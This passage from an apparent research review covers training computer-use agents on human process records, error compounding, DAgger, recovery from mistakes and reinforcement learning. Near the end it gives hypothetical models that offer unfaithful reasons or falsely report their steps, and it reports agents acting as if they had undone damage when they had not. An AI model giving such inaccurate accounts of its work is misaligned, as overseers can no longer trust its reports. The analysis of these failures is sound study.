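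Training on this data helped a 7-billion-parameter model much more with finding things on the screen than with finishing tasks. On OSWorld-G, which tests whether a model can locate the right button or field, its accuracy rose from 54.7% to 67.6%. On OSWorld, a model with both video training and later fine-tuning completed 12.3% of tasks, compared with 10.4% for one with fine-tuning alone, a difference of about seven tasks. The improvement was larger on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, from 23.3% to 31.9%.

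*Video2GUI* used more than 100 times as many videos as *VideoAgentTrek* but gained less on desktop tasks. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different base models and fine-tuning data. Still, it gives little reason to think that more tutorials alone will produce a capable agent. In Song and colleagues' tests, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks without any videos.

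One result suggests that the order of steps matters. When Xiong and colleagues left out the part of training in which the model predicts actions over a whole sequence, the AndroidWorld score fell from 31.9% to 24.1%, almost to the level without video training. Accuracy at locating things on the screen fell much less, from 56.9% to 54.6% on a second test of that skill.

Xie, Fei and colleagues took a similar approach in *T2T Technical Report* (November 2026), using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the main labeller. They extracted 937,912 steps from 16,974 videos. Their system also checks that the button or field is visible before assigning it a location, because models tend to assign a likely location even when the target isn't visible, such as the top right corner for a close button. Training on part of this data raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OSWorld-G from 56.9% to 61.5%, and its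 success at single steps on Android phones from 72.6% to 80.4%. Neither test requires the model to complete a whole task.

Developers can also use inverse dynamics without labelling any videos. In *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026), the agent itself first learns to infer actions from pairs of screens, then learns to carry out tasks. Alternatively, a model can learn its own codes for the changes between frames, as Google DeepMind's Genie does for video. This method needs no recorded inputs, but someone still has to connect the codes to real keys and clicks before an agent can use them.

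### What tutorials leave out

Most of the desktop videos in these projects are tutorials, which are a poor sample of how people work. Presenters usually know the steps before they start recording, and they can rehearse, record a second take, and cut out mistakes. Someone making a chart for the first time might open two wrong menus, read a help page and undo a change, while a tutorial on the same chart might show only the four clicks that worked. The tutorial leaves out the search for those clicks, as do most accepted pull requests.

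The developers' filters make the sample even tidier. Lu and colleagues looked for videos in English with captions, little zooming and a clear view of the whole screen. Xiong and colleagues scored the first minute of each video on how clear the teaching and the recording were, and kept about a fifth of those they scored. Xie and colleagues removed idle pauses. These filters are sensible ways to get readable actions from videos, but they favour people who are explaining something over people who are trying to work it out.

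An agent that learns only from such videos may do well until something goes wrong. If it opens the wrong menu, it is in a situation the presenter avoided or edited out, which is how compounding error starts. Lu and colleagues suggest that long videos taught their model to persist through failures, because it improved when they raised the limit from 20 steps to 50 and the other copy didn't. But the improvement was about six tasks, and it may just mean that the better model was more often partway through a task when it ran out of steps.

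Video editing can also mislead the labeller. If a presenter cuts out a minute of typing, a whole paragraph appears in a single frame, as if someone had pasted it. The labeller might then infer a paste, and an earlier copy, that never happened. Xie and colleagues give less weight to changes that affect the whole screen, which helps with cuts to a different scene but not with this kind of cut.

Tutorial presenters often add arrows or coloured boxes around the button they are about to click, and a model can learn to rely on these markings instead of the interface itself. The cursor is also a hint, because it is usually resting on the button just before the click. Xie and colleagues discard videos with many added markings. For each click, they search backwards for a frame in which the button is visible and the cursor is somewhere else.

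Livestreams and unedited recordings of games should contain more mistakes and recoveries than tutorials do, and Standard Intelligence lists coding livestreams among the kinds of video now available for training. None of these projects tested whether such videos teach a model to recover better. The nearest comparison is in the Minecraft study by Baker and colleagues. After further training on published videos of the early game, their model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before. When it was trained instead on recordings of contractors building a house, it made 213 times as many. The contractors' recordings also had true labels and a fixed task that required crafting, so the gap can't be attributed to editing or rehearsal. It shows that a small set of recordings made for a purpose can change a model's behaviour far more than a selection of published videos.

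## Learning from recorded computer use when the person's reasoning is missing

A recorder that runs while someone works can log clicks and keystrokes directly, so nobody has to infer them from video, but it doesn't capture the person's reasons for each step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *OpenCUA* that a model learns little from such recordings alone, so they had a language model generate reasoning for each step.

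The AgentNet dataset contains 22,625 tasks that people recorded on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu computers. Over 600 people contributed, including students, crowdworkers and employees of annotation companies. They chose their own tasks, mostly using applications and websites from a list of about 200, and the average task took 18.6 steps.

### From raw input to training examples

A typical task produces thousands of raw events, most of them mouse movements. Wang and colleagues used fixed rules to merge these events into a small set of actions.

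| Raw recording | Action in the training data |
|---|---|
| Dozens of cursor positions, then a button press and release | One click, where the cursor ended up |
| Twelve small turns of the mouse wheel in one direction | One scroll |
| Eight separate key presses | Type "Features" |
| Ctrl held down while C is pressed | The shortcut Ctrl+C |

The model also needs a screen image for each action. As in the tutorial videos, the frame just before a click shows where to click, because the cursor is already on the button. Wang and colleagues therefore find the moment the mouse started moving and search backwards from there for the last visually distinct frame. They also add a final screen to each task, paired with an action that declares the task finished, so that the model learns when to stop.

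### What the added reasoning contributes

Wang and colleagues first trained a model on only the screens and actions from about 27,000 recordings, including some they did not release. The model completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, about 16 out of 369, and adding more recordings improved it very little.

They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write up to three things for each step: a description of the screen, a thought that reviews earlier steps and plans the next one, and a concise statement of the action. If $h_t$ is what the model can see at step $t$ (the task, the last three screenshots and short descriptions of earlier actions), $r_t$ is the written reasoning and $a_t$ is the action, training now maximises

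$$\log p(r_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \log p(r_t \mid h_t) + \log p(a_t \mid h_t, r_t).$$

The second term is fairly easy, because the reasoning usually makes clear what comes next. The difficulty is now in the first term, where the model has to work out a plan. It still has to infer what the person wanted, but it does so in words, and language models are trained on far more text than mouse coordinates.

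Claude wrote each thought from input that included the person's action, a red marker on the spot they clicked, and an enlarged image of the area around it. So the reasoning always leads to the recorded action, whatever the person was thinking. The same is true of the rationales that GPT-5 wrote for the tutorials in *VideoAgentTrek*.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full recipe scored 9.8% on OSWorld with 7,000 recordings and 18.5% with 27,000. Most of the additional recordings came from Windows and macOS, even though OSWorld runs on Ubuntu.

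The reasoning may not account for the whole difference between 4.4% and 18.5%. The recipe also covers how much history the model reads and how much general text and image data is mixed in, and none of the experiments removes only the reasoning. The closest are three tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, with OSWorld scores in percent.

| What the test compared | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
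| Training on short reasoning, or on longer reasoning that reflects on mistakes | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| Training with a thought in every example, or with all three levels of detail mixed | 13.1 | 18.5 |
| Acting without writing a thought first, or after writing one | 16.9 | 18.5 |

In the first test, better reasoning raised the score by 3.8 points, or about 14 tasks, but both models had some reasoning. In the second test, the model improved when some of its examples had no written reasoning, so more written reasoning isn't always better.

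In the third and most informative test, a model trained with reasoning scored only 1.6 points lower when it skipped the thought and went straight to the action. That difference could easily be noise, since three identical runs of another OpenCUA model scored from 23.1% to 26.2%. Thinking before acting therefore can't explain most of the 14-point gap. If the reasoning was responsible, it must have worked mainly by changing what the model learned during training. The reasoning probably accounts for at least a few of the 14 points and may account for most of them, but these tests can't give a narrower estimate.

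The project's best result, 45.0%, is even weaker evidence about reasoning. It came from a model with 72 billion parameters, while models with 7 and 32 billion scored 26.6% and 34.8% with the same limit of 100 steps. The largest model also trained on more recordings, several times as much data in its first stage, and 8,000 agent trajectories from a system built on OpenAI's o3.

In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison missing from OpenCUA, but used an agent's steps instead of people's. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on successful runs by GPT-5.5, once with GPT-5.5's reasoning and once without it. The table shows success rates in percent.

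| Tasks | Before training | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 22.6 | 37.2 | 44.8 |
| Browser | 4.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Phone | 14.6 | 21.4 | 26.8 |

Here the reasoning accounts for between a fifth and just under half of the improvement. Unlike the model in OpenCUA, this one improved a good deal when trained on actions alone. It was newer, and its training data contained only runs that had passed an automatic check.

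The benefit of adding reasoning also depended on which model wrote it. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used desktop runs by Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker model than GPT-5.5, the actions alone were about as useful as GPT-5.5's, but adding Qwen's reasoning helped little. This suggests another explanation for OpenCUA's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much more knowledge of software than the small models trained on its text, so they may have improved by picking up that knowledge, rather than because the text recovered what people had been thinking. Having models of different strengths explain the same human recordings would help test this.

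### Learning from mistakes without copying them

Earlier projects asked people for flawless demonstrations. Wang and colleagues allowed mistakes because they wanted the model to learn to notice and correct them, but not to copy them.

Their solution was to have Claude check every step by comparing the screens before and after it. If the step was wrong or redundant, Claude explained why, and training skipped that step. In effect, the objective becomes

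$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(r_t, a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for the steps that Claude flagged and 1 for all others.

Suppose the person adding a table chooses three columns instead of two, and then deletes one. Training does not reward the model for predicting the wrong choice, but that choice stays in the history at the next step, where the model learns to write that the table has one column too many and to delete it. In their arithmetic experiments, Ye and colleagues also trained models on the mistakes, and the models still rarely made them, so skipping the mistakes may not always be necessary.

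The 3.8-point gain in the first test came from this reflective reasoning. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the model had become better at correcting itself, but the test counted only completed tasks, not how often the model corrected itself. They also report that current models are still poor at recognising their own mistakes and often waste steps in repetitive loops.

The method relies on Claude to tell useful steps from useless ones. If someone opens a menu to see what it contains and then closes it, the screen looks the same as before, so Claude might call the step redundant. But it may have been the most useful step of the task for a person who doesn't know the program.

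### Turning a recording into instructions

A recording can also help a model that never trains on it. Another model can turn the recording into written instructions, often called a skill, for an agent to read before it starts the task. This suits knowledge specific to one person or company. For example, an agent submitting an expense claim has to use the right internal website and attach the right receipts, and general training won't cover these details.

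*Work2Skill* (2026) tested this with 350 successful demonstrations totaling about eight and a half hours. The recorder captured video, mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree where available. This tree is the list of buttons and labels that an operating system provides for screen readers. An AI agent then studied each recording, looking up specific images or stretches of video as questions came up, and wrote the instructions. It tried to replace details such as names and dates with general descriptions, while keeping the rules, the order of steps and the checks that show the task is done.

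The table shows four models' average scores out of 100, with partial credit, before and after they received the instructions they had written. The office tasks come from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal and office work.

| Model | Demonstrated office tasks | Office tasks with changed details | Demonstrated OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 → 85.3 | 73.5 → 81.8 | 74.5 → 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 → 86.2 | 83.3 → 87.2 | 79.2 → 82.3 |
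| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.4 → 44.6 | 42.9 → 51.6 | 32.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 → 34.1 | 27.8 → 36.3 | 27.5 → 33.4 |

GPT-5.5 fully completed 31 of the 64 demonstrated office tasks with instructions and 15 without. Some improvement is expected, because a person had already shown how to do these exact tasks. The tasks in the middle column are a better test because they use the same applications with different details, such as another destination, date and seat for a flight. The gains there are about as large. It is still unclear whether instructions for booking a flight would help with a different kind of task.

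A further test with GPT-5.5 suggests that the improvement didn't come merely from having a written plan. When the agent writing the instructions couldn't see the still images from the recording, the score on the office tasks fell by 10.6 points, to about what the model scored with no instructions. Poor instructions can also do harm. Those that an earlier method, ShowUI-Aloha, produced from the same recordings slightly lowered the OSWorld scores of all four models.

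Here too, the benefit depends on which model writes the instructions. Instructions written by the small Qwen3.5-9B raised GPT-5.5's score on the office tasks by only 1.1 points, while GPT-5.5's own instructions raised it by 10.5. GPT-5.5's instructions helped Qwen3.5-9B slightly more than its own did, but they didn't make up for the weaker agent, which still scored only 36.7.

Unlike a change to a model's weights, a skill needs only one demonstration, works with different models, and is something a person can read and correct. But it covers only one workflow and doesn't make the model better at anything else. Following a skill also differs from imitating the person's process. *Work2Skill* discarded unsuccessful demonstrations, and the agent wrote up the rest as a procedure, much like a manual, so the agent that reads it doesn't learn how the person searched for the right menu.

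Both OpenAI and Anthropic now offer this approach in their products. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* lets people show Codex, its coding agent, a workflow on a Mac. Codex then turns the demonstration into a skill. OpenAI recommends the feature for work that is repetitive, depends on personal preferences or is easier to show than to describe, such as filing an expense or downloading a regular report. According to Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026), OpenAI released it on June 18, 2026, users can edit the skill, and other companies' agents can read the same format. It also works in ChatGPT Work, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*. Anthropic's Claude app for Mac has a similar feature called Record a skill. *Work2Skill* mentions both products but doesn't test them, so its results provide little evidence of how well they work.

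### Human recordings and agents' own practice

Agents have improved quickly since OpenCUA. In 2025 it scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, then the best result for an open model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4%. The next table gives scores that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 for the original OSWorld tasks and for OSWorld 2.1, a newer set of 108 longer tasks.

| Model | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.1 |
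|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.1 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open weights) | 59.2 | 2.4 |

A specialised model can do well on the original tasks with far fewer resources. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters scored 80.2 on OSWorld-Verified but only 36.9 on OSWorld 2.0.

The way agents work is changing too. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) let eight models write short programs that combine clicks with commands, and choose when to look at the screen. On 82 of the newer OSWorld tasks, the average score with partial credit rose from 45.3 to 64.9, and the models needed about half as many steps. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 75.7, but fully completed only 46.3% of the tasks.

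Recordings of ordinary work may not be the best examples for an agent to copy. A person updating 29 customer records will usually click through them one by one, while an agent can write a loop to update them all. Wang and colleagues note that the people they recorded may not have known the most efficient methods, such as shortcuts or scripts.

Recent projects also rely more on agents' own practice. *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to use scientific software. The model completed 5.9% of test tasks before training, 9.5% after training on human recordings, and 36.5% after training on 10,000 steps that agents had collected with the OS-Wizard method. With the full set of about 55,000 steps, it reached 64.1%.

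The agents' large advantage is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the source or amount of the human data. OS-Wizard's agents could also enter commands directly into the programs. In another test, leaving out all runs with such commands cut the score from 55.0% to 26.6% with the same amount of data, so part of the advantage comes from the kind of action and not from who took it.

These projects still use material made by people. OS-Wizard's agents read manuals and tutorials before exploring a program. Yu and colleagues start from instructional videos on YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. They infer what the presenters did, break it down into reusable operations and combine these into new tasks, which agents then attempt in virtual machines. The videos mostly supply realistic tasks, and the agents work out most of the steps. Yu and colleagues don't collect human recordings on a large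 scale because, they say, such recordings are expensive and cover a limited range of applications.

If a program can check whether a task is complete, an agent can also improve without imitating anyone's steps. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues first trained their small model on GPT-5.5's runs, then used outcome-based reinforcement learning to raise its score from 60.0% to 72.8% on browser tasks and from 32.8% to 38.6% on office software.

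These projects don't show what share of all training still depends on human recordings. Liu, Ding and colleagues write that existing datasets still rely heavily on them, and the pretrained models in these experiments may already have learned from such recordings. The share is even less clear for the leading commercial agents. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that the developers of those agents kept their training data secret, and Zhou, Li and colleagues describe the leading systems of 2026 as still largely closed.

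## Whether imitating the process makes a model more reliable

An agent that completes most short tasks can still be too unreliable for a long one. A reliable model makes few errors per step, recovers from them, and performs steadily in unfamiliar situations. Finished work can help a model make fewer errors, but it contains no examples of recovery. Process records sometimes show people recovering from errors, which is the main reason to expect these records to improve reliability.

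Recovering from errors matters because even small error rates add up. Suppose a model gets 99% of its steps right, its errors are independent, and any error it fails to repair ruins the task. If it repairs none of its errors, it completes $0.99^{100}$, or about 36.6%, of 100-step tasks. If it repairs half, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes about 60.6%. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes about 90.5%.

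Benchmark tasks are also getting longer. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that OSWorld 2.0 raised the length of a typical task from about 30 tool calls to more than 300. Without repairing any errors, the model in this example would complete 74% of 30-step tasks but only 5% of 300-step tasks. Repairing nine errors in ten would raise its completion rate on 300-step tasks to 74%.

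### How quickly errors compound

Real errors are not independent, because one wrong step makes others more likely. The best-known bound on this compounding error comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average chance that a cloned policy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the demonstrator $\pi^*$ in the situations the demonstrator reached. If each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost, then

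$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The square comes from assuming that the clone never gets back on track. At each of the $T$ steps, it has a chance of about $\varepsilon$ of going wrong for the first time, after which it may get every remaining step wrong, up to $T$ of them. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 10 extra mistakes, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step. On some problems a clone does perform this badly, but one that can recover from its mistakes does better.

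Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

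The clone now learns what to do after its own mistakes. If $\varepsilon$ is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to $T$. When the expert cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

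Many computer-use errors seem to be repairable, though some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *Plover* (2026) tested an agent on 38 tasks. People fixed all the failed browser and word-processing runs and most of the other failed runs, with about two interventions per task.

A process record can't replace the expert in step 3 of DAgger, because it shows only what the person did in situations the person reached. Recent projects use a stronger model as the expert instead. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an older variant, AggreVaTe, in which the learner starts a task and an expert finishes it. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses much the same method with language models, switching to the expert at a random turn. This approach lacks DAgger's full guarantee, because after the switch the expert's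 actions determine which situations come next.

Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning can avoid the square without asking an expert anything. Instead of the average error per step, they bound the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator at any point in a task. Until the first departure, both face the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. If $R$ is the highest total reward a task can bring, a departure costs at most $R$. Training on $n$ recordings with the logarithmic loss then gives, with probability $1-\delta$,

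$$\text{shortfall in expected reward} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among.

The number of steps does not appear in the formula. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and a reward of 1 for completing the task, the clone's success rate would be within 8.5 percentage points of the demonstrator's with 95% confidence, whether the task took ten steps or 10,000. A neural network can represent far more policies, so these numbers only illustrate the formula. If every step earns up to 1, the maximum total reward $R$ equals the number of steps $T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$.

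The result requires that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly, and that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. The clone must also share parameters across all steps, as a language model does, because learning a separate policy for each step would make the result depend on $T$ again through $|\Pi|$. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, DAgger and similar methods can't improve on cloning without further assumptions about the candidate policies.

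Recordings of people don't meet the first two conditions. A model that reads only the last three screenshots can't match someone who is acting on an email they read ten minutes ago. People also vary in how they work, and with a variable demonstrator the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of $T$. Variation adds to the bound only when it affects the result, as when someone checks a total only some of the time. Alternating between Ctrl+S and the Save button adds nothing. The older bound is too pessimistic for cloning in general, but the newer guarantee doesn't cover recordings of people at work.

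### Mistakes and repairs in the record

The argument for process records is that they already contain some of what DAgger has to collect by querying an expert: responses to situations that have gone wrong. The programmer who wrote a guard that returned `None` and then changed it has shown how to correct a faulty guard. This can make a model more reliable only if the training data includes the repair, the model will need it, and the model learns it without becoming equally likely to make the mistake.

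Many datasets contain no examples of people correcting mistakes. Hu and colleagues compared seven existing training sets for computer use and classed four as containing only flawless runs, including the tutorial data from *VideoAgentTrek*. OpenCUA's AgentNet recordings keep people's mistakes, but the step-by-step check that flags them can miss some. If someone copies a figure from the wrong row and notices ten steps later, the screens just before and after the error may look fine. The step would then probably pass as correct, and training would reward the model for imitating it.

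The repairs in the data may also be the wrong kind. Hu and colleagues estimated from 100 AgentNet recordings that 84.3% of people's mistakes were execution errors, such as a misplaced click, a typo or a wrong menu. In 619 failed runs by six AI agents, they found that execution errors caused only 19.1% of the failures, while planning or perception errors caused 57.3%. In one run, an agent counted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies. The agents' errors typically took 17 steps to become evident. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between training data and the failures of 12 agents.

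The percentages may overstate how much people's and agents' mistakes differ, because Hu and colleagues counted only agents' errors that went unrepaired in failed runs. If an agent missed a button, noticed and clicked again, its mistake would not appear in those figures, though the same mistake by a person would appear in AgentNet's. Even so, people in these recordings rarely repair the kinds of errors that make agents fail.

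A model that imitated a person perfectly would reproduce both their mistakes and their repairs, which may still be worthwhile. Under the assumptions of the earlier arithmetic, a model that errs on 2% of steps and repairs 95% of its errors completes 90.5% of 100-step tasks, far more than a model that errs half as often and repairs nothing. Models can also learn to repair mistakes without learning to make them, as in the arithmetic experiments of Ye and colleagues. Like OpenCUA's developers, Bu and colleagues train only on steps that pass automatic checks, but leave the mistakes in the history that the model reads.

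### A controlled test of learning to repair

Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence that examples of repair improve reliability. They ran agents on long office workflows, found the mistake that caused each failure, and restored the computer to various points up to 25 steps after the mistake. From each point, a model tried to finish the task with hints about what had gone wrong. If an automatic check confirmed success, the researchers removed the hints and kept the run as training data. Training rewarded the model for predicting the repair but not the mistake.

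They trained one copy of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 of these runs, and another on the same number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows. The table shows how often each copy noticed an earlier error without being warned, and how many MyPCBench tasks it completed from a clean start in at least one of three attempts.

| Training data | Errors noticed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
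| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Runs with repairs | 35.2% | 24.5% |

The amount of data was the same, so the advantage in the last row must come from what the runs contained. The training took place in an office environment, but it also helped on Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites, where completion rose from 24.1% without the training to 34.9% with the repair data.

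However, AI models took all of these steps. Agents made the mistakes, and models in other runs repaired them. The experiment supports the reasoning behind process imitation, but it does not show whether people's repairs of their own mistakes, which differ from those of AI agents, would help as much. The Pencil Code study did use people's own repairs, but its repair test did not include a model trained only on finished programs for comparison.

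Complete recovery remained rare even after this training. When the model took over immediately after one of its own mistakes, it completed the task in at least one of three attempts 4.7% of the time, up from 1.2%. It never completed the task when it took over twenty or more steps after the mistake.

### How well current agents recover

Stronger agents also have trouble recovering from their own errors. Hu and colleagues had six agents resume their own failed runs without telling them anything was wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, but even from its best starting point it completed only 25.5% of tasks in three attempts. These cases are hard by design, since the agent had already failed to repair the error once.

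Noticing an error helped little. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed up to 44.0% of its errors but completed at most 7.7% of the tasks. Across all six agents, runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent noticed the problem and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often pointed out the problem but left the affected files or records unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences.

OpenCUA learned largely from recordings of people, with reflective reasoning added by Claude. Bu and colleagues tested how different agents handled the same faulty starting points. The 32-billion-parameter version of OpenCUA detected 50.3% of errors, compared with 33.9% for GPT-5.1 and 38.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. It completed 45.5% of tasks when it took over right after the mistake, but only 25.9% when it took over five steps later. Its higher detection rate may come from the reflective reasoning, but the models differ in too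 many other ways to be sure.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, studied the narrower skill of returning the computer to an earlier state. They took a successful run, interrupted it with wrong actions, and let the agent continue. To test whether the agent had undone the damage, they replayed the rest of the original run and checked whether it still succeeded. This catches hidden changes, such as an altered settings file, that would not show in a screenshot.

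Agents rarely returned to the earlier state unprompted. When the researchers asked them to, the success rate rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points. General models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most, and models with extensive extra training on computer use improved much less. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken the ability to go back. This is a reasonable worry about training on polished demonstrations, but the study compared existing models and did not vary their training data. Agents can also fix a mistake without returning to the earlier state, so the unprompted scores understate how often they recover from mistakes.

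Trying to recover can make matters worse. Bang and colleagues found that some agents carried on as if they had restored an earlier screen when they had not. When the researchers added a recovery procedure to ordinary OSWorld tasks, average success rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B, a specialised agent, but each figure comes from only two runs and the differences are within the noise.

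### Clues that work only in the recordings

A clone can also fail in an unfamiliar situation because it learned to rely on the wrong clue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings, the light is usually on while the driver is braking, so a clone can predict braking well from the light instead of the road. When the clone drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

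Something similar could happen with computer use. On some computers, a scrollbar appears only while a person is scrolling. Suppose someone scrolls ten times to find a row in a spreadsheet and then clicks on it. The person keeps scrolling because the row isn't visible yet, but a clone could learn to scroll whenever it sees the scrollbar. This rule gets nine of the eleven actions right, missing only the first scroll and the final click. A clone that followed it would never start scrolling by itself, and if something else made the scrollbar appear, it would never stop.

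A test on held-out recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the scrollbar is just as good a clue there. De Haan and colleagues showed this with the video game Pong by displaying the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. The clone that could see it predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that couldn't, but played worse. They also cite a simulated driving experiment in which a model given the car's past path predicted held-out data better than a model without it, but covered only about half the distance.

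Process records are full of such clues, because much of what is on the screen results from the person's own earlier actions. OpenCUA's developers remove one of them, the cursor already resting on the button, by using an earlier frame. The history of actions is harder to remove, since the model needs it to keep track of the task. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes how models trained by imitation learn to repeat the previous action when they are given a history. Hu and colleagues recorded an agent that waited 96 times in a row for a command it had never managed to enter. That looks like the same problem, although a misreading of the screen could also explain it.

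De Haan and colleagues train a policy that can use any subset of the possible clues, then find the right subset by experiment. Either an expert says what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or the policy tries the subsets and keeps the ones that earn the most reward. For the scrollbar, it would be enough to show a person the same spreadsheet with and without it and see what they do. A recording alone can't show which clue the person used if the clues always appear together. More detailed recordings may still help. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people were looking to discourage a clone from relying on irrelevant parts of the image.

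Imitating successful runs can also make a model better on average but worse at some tasks. *MedUIGym* (2026) trained two models on agents' successful runs in medical software. The average score of the larger one, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 6.8 to 13.7, and its success rate on one group of patient-record tasks rose from 17.4% to 35.4%. But both models succeeded less often than before on two other groups of tasks.

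### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Outcome-based reinforcement learning deals with compounding error more directly. The model practises in the situations its own actions lead to, as in DAgger, but a check of the final result replaces the expert. As in Minecraft, though, it can reinforce only what the model sometimes does. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that has gone off course rarely takes a correct action, so there is little to reward. The paper's method gives the agent written guidance from that point on, then trains it to continue the same way without the guidance.

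Developers therefore tend to start with imitation. *UI-Mate* (2026) starts with supervised training on agent runs that passed a step-by-step check, then uses reinforcement learning to improve task completion and recovery. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) adds corrections of the model's own errors to the supervised stage, so the model has some practice at recovery before reinforcement learning begins.

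Reinforcement learning after imitation usually raises success rates, but published results seldom show whether it works better than more imitation would. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on AI-generated demonstrations, and it completed 49.7% of OSWorld tasks. Reinforcement learning raised this to 54.2%, but it was added to the imitation training, so the two scores don't reflect equal amounts of data or computation.

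Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, raised an existing agent's success on OSWorld from 28.3% to 43.2% without new demonstrations. A vision-language model judged from the final screen whether the agent had completed the task. Approving failed runs teaches the agent to fail, so Sumyk and Kosovan measured how often the model wrongly approved or rejected a run and adjusted the rewards to compensate. This adjustment added an average of 5.1 percentage points across three benchmarks. But they didn't compare the agent with a version trained on demonstrations of the same tasks, so the study doesn't show which method is better.

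Studies have directly compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on a much simpler skill, finding the right place to click. *GuirlVG* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning outperformed supervised training with less data. But *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) found that reinforcement learning added little to a model already trained on high-quality human data, perhaps because few errors remained to correct. The model's developers caution against generalising from this result. Errors also cannot compound in a single click, so neither study tests the main advantage that reinforcement learning should have.

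To compare the methods fairly over whole tasks, researchers would have to give both the same starting model, tasks and amount of computation. Matching the number of demonstrations wouldn't be enough, because reinforcement learning produces its own data during training.

They would also have to measure more than task completion. Kang and colleagues tested their model on OS-BLIND, a benchmark of instructions that look harmless but lead to harm because of the circumstances in which the agent carries them out. After imitation training, which included examples of refusing and of working around hazards, the model avoided harm in 66.3% of cases. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion, it avoided harm in 64.3%.

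## Whether imitating the process makes a model more transparent

When an agent fails to repair its own mistake, a person may still catch it, but only by following what the agent is doing. A model that works in steps like a person's seems easier to follow than one that produces a finished file all at once. Whether it is more transparent depends on what "transparent" means. The word can mean that people can inspect the model's steps, that the reasons it gives are faithful (they are what led to its actions), or that someone who knows the trade can predict its steps.

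A model can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose three models each write the averaging function.

| What the model does | Inspectable | Faithful | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a full log of a strange series of edits, and gives a reason for the guard that played no part in them | Yes | No | No |
| Leaves no log, returns −1 for an empty list, and correctly explains that a settings file required it | No | Yes | No |
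| Leaves no log, writes the usual guard, and falsely reports adding it after a failed test | No | No | Yes |

### Inspecting the steps

The software around a model mostly determines whether people can inspect the model's steps, because it can keep a log however the model was trained. Training affects how many steps there are to inspect. A model trained on finished programs may write the averaging function in one go, while one trained on edit histories may write it in several edits, with a test in between.

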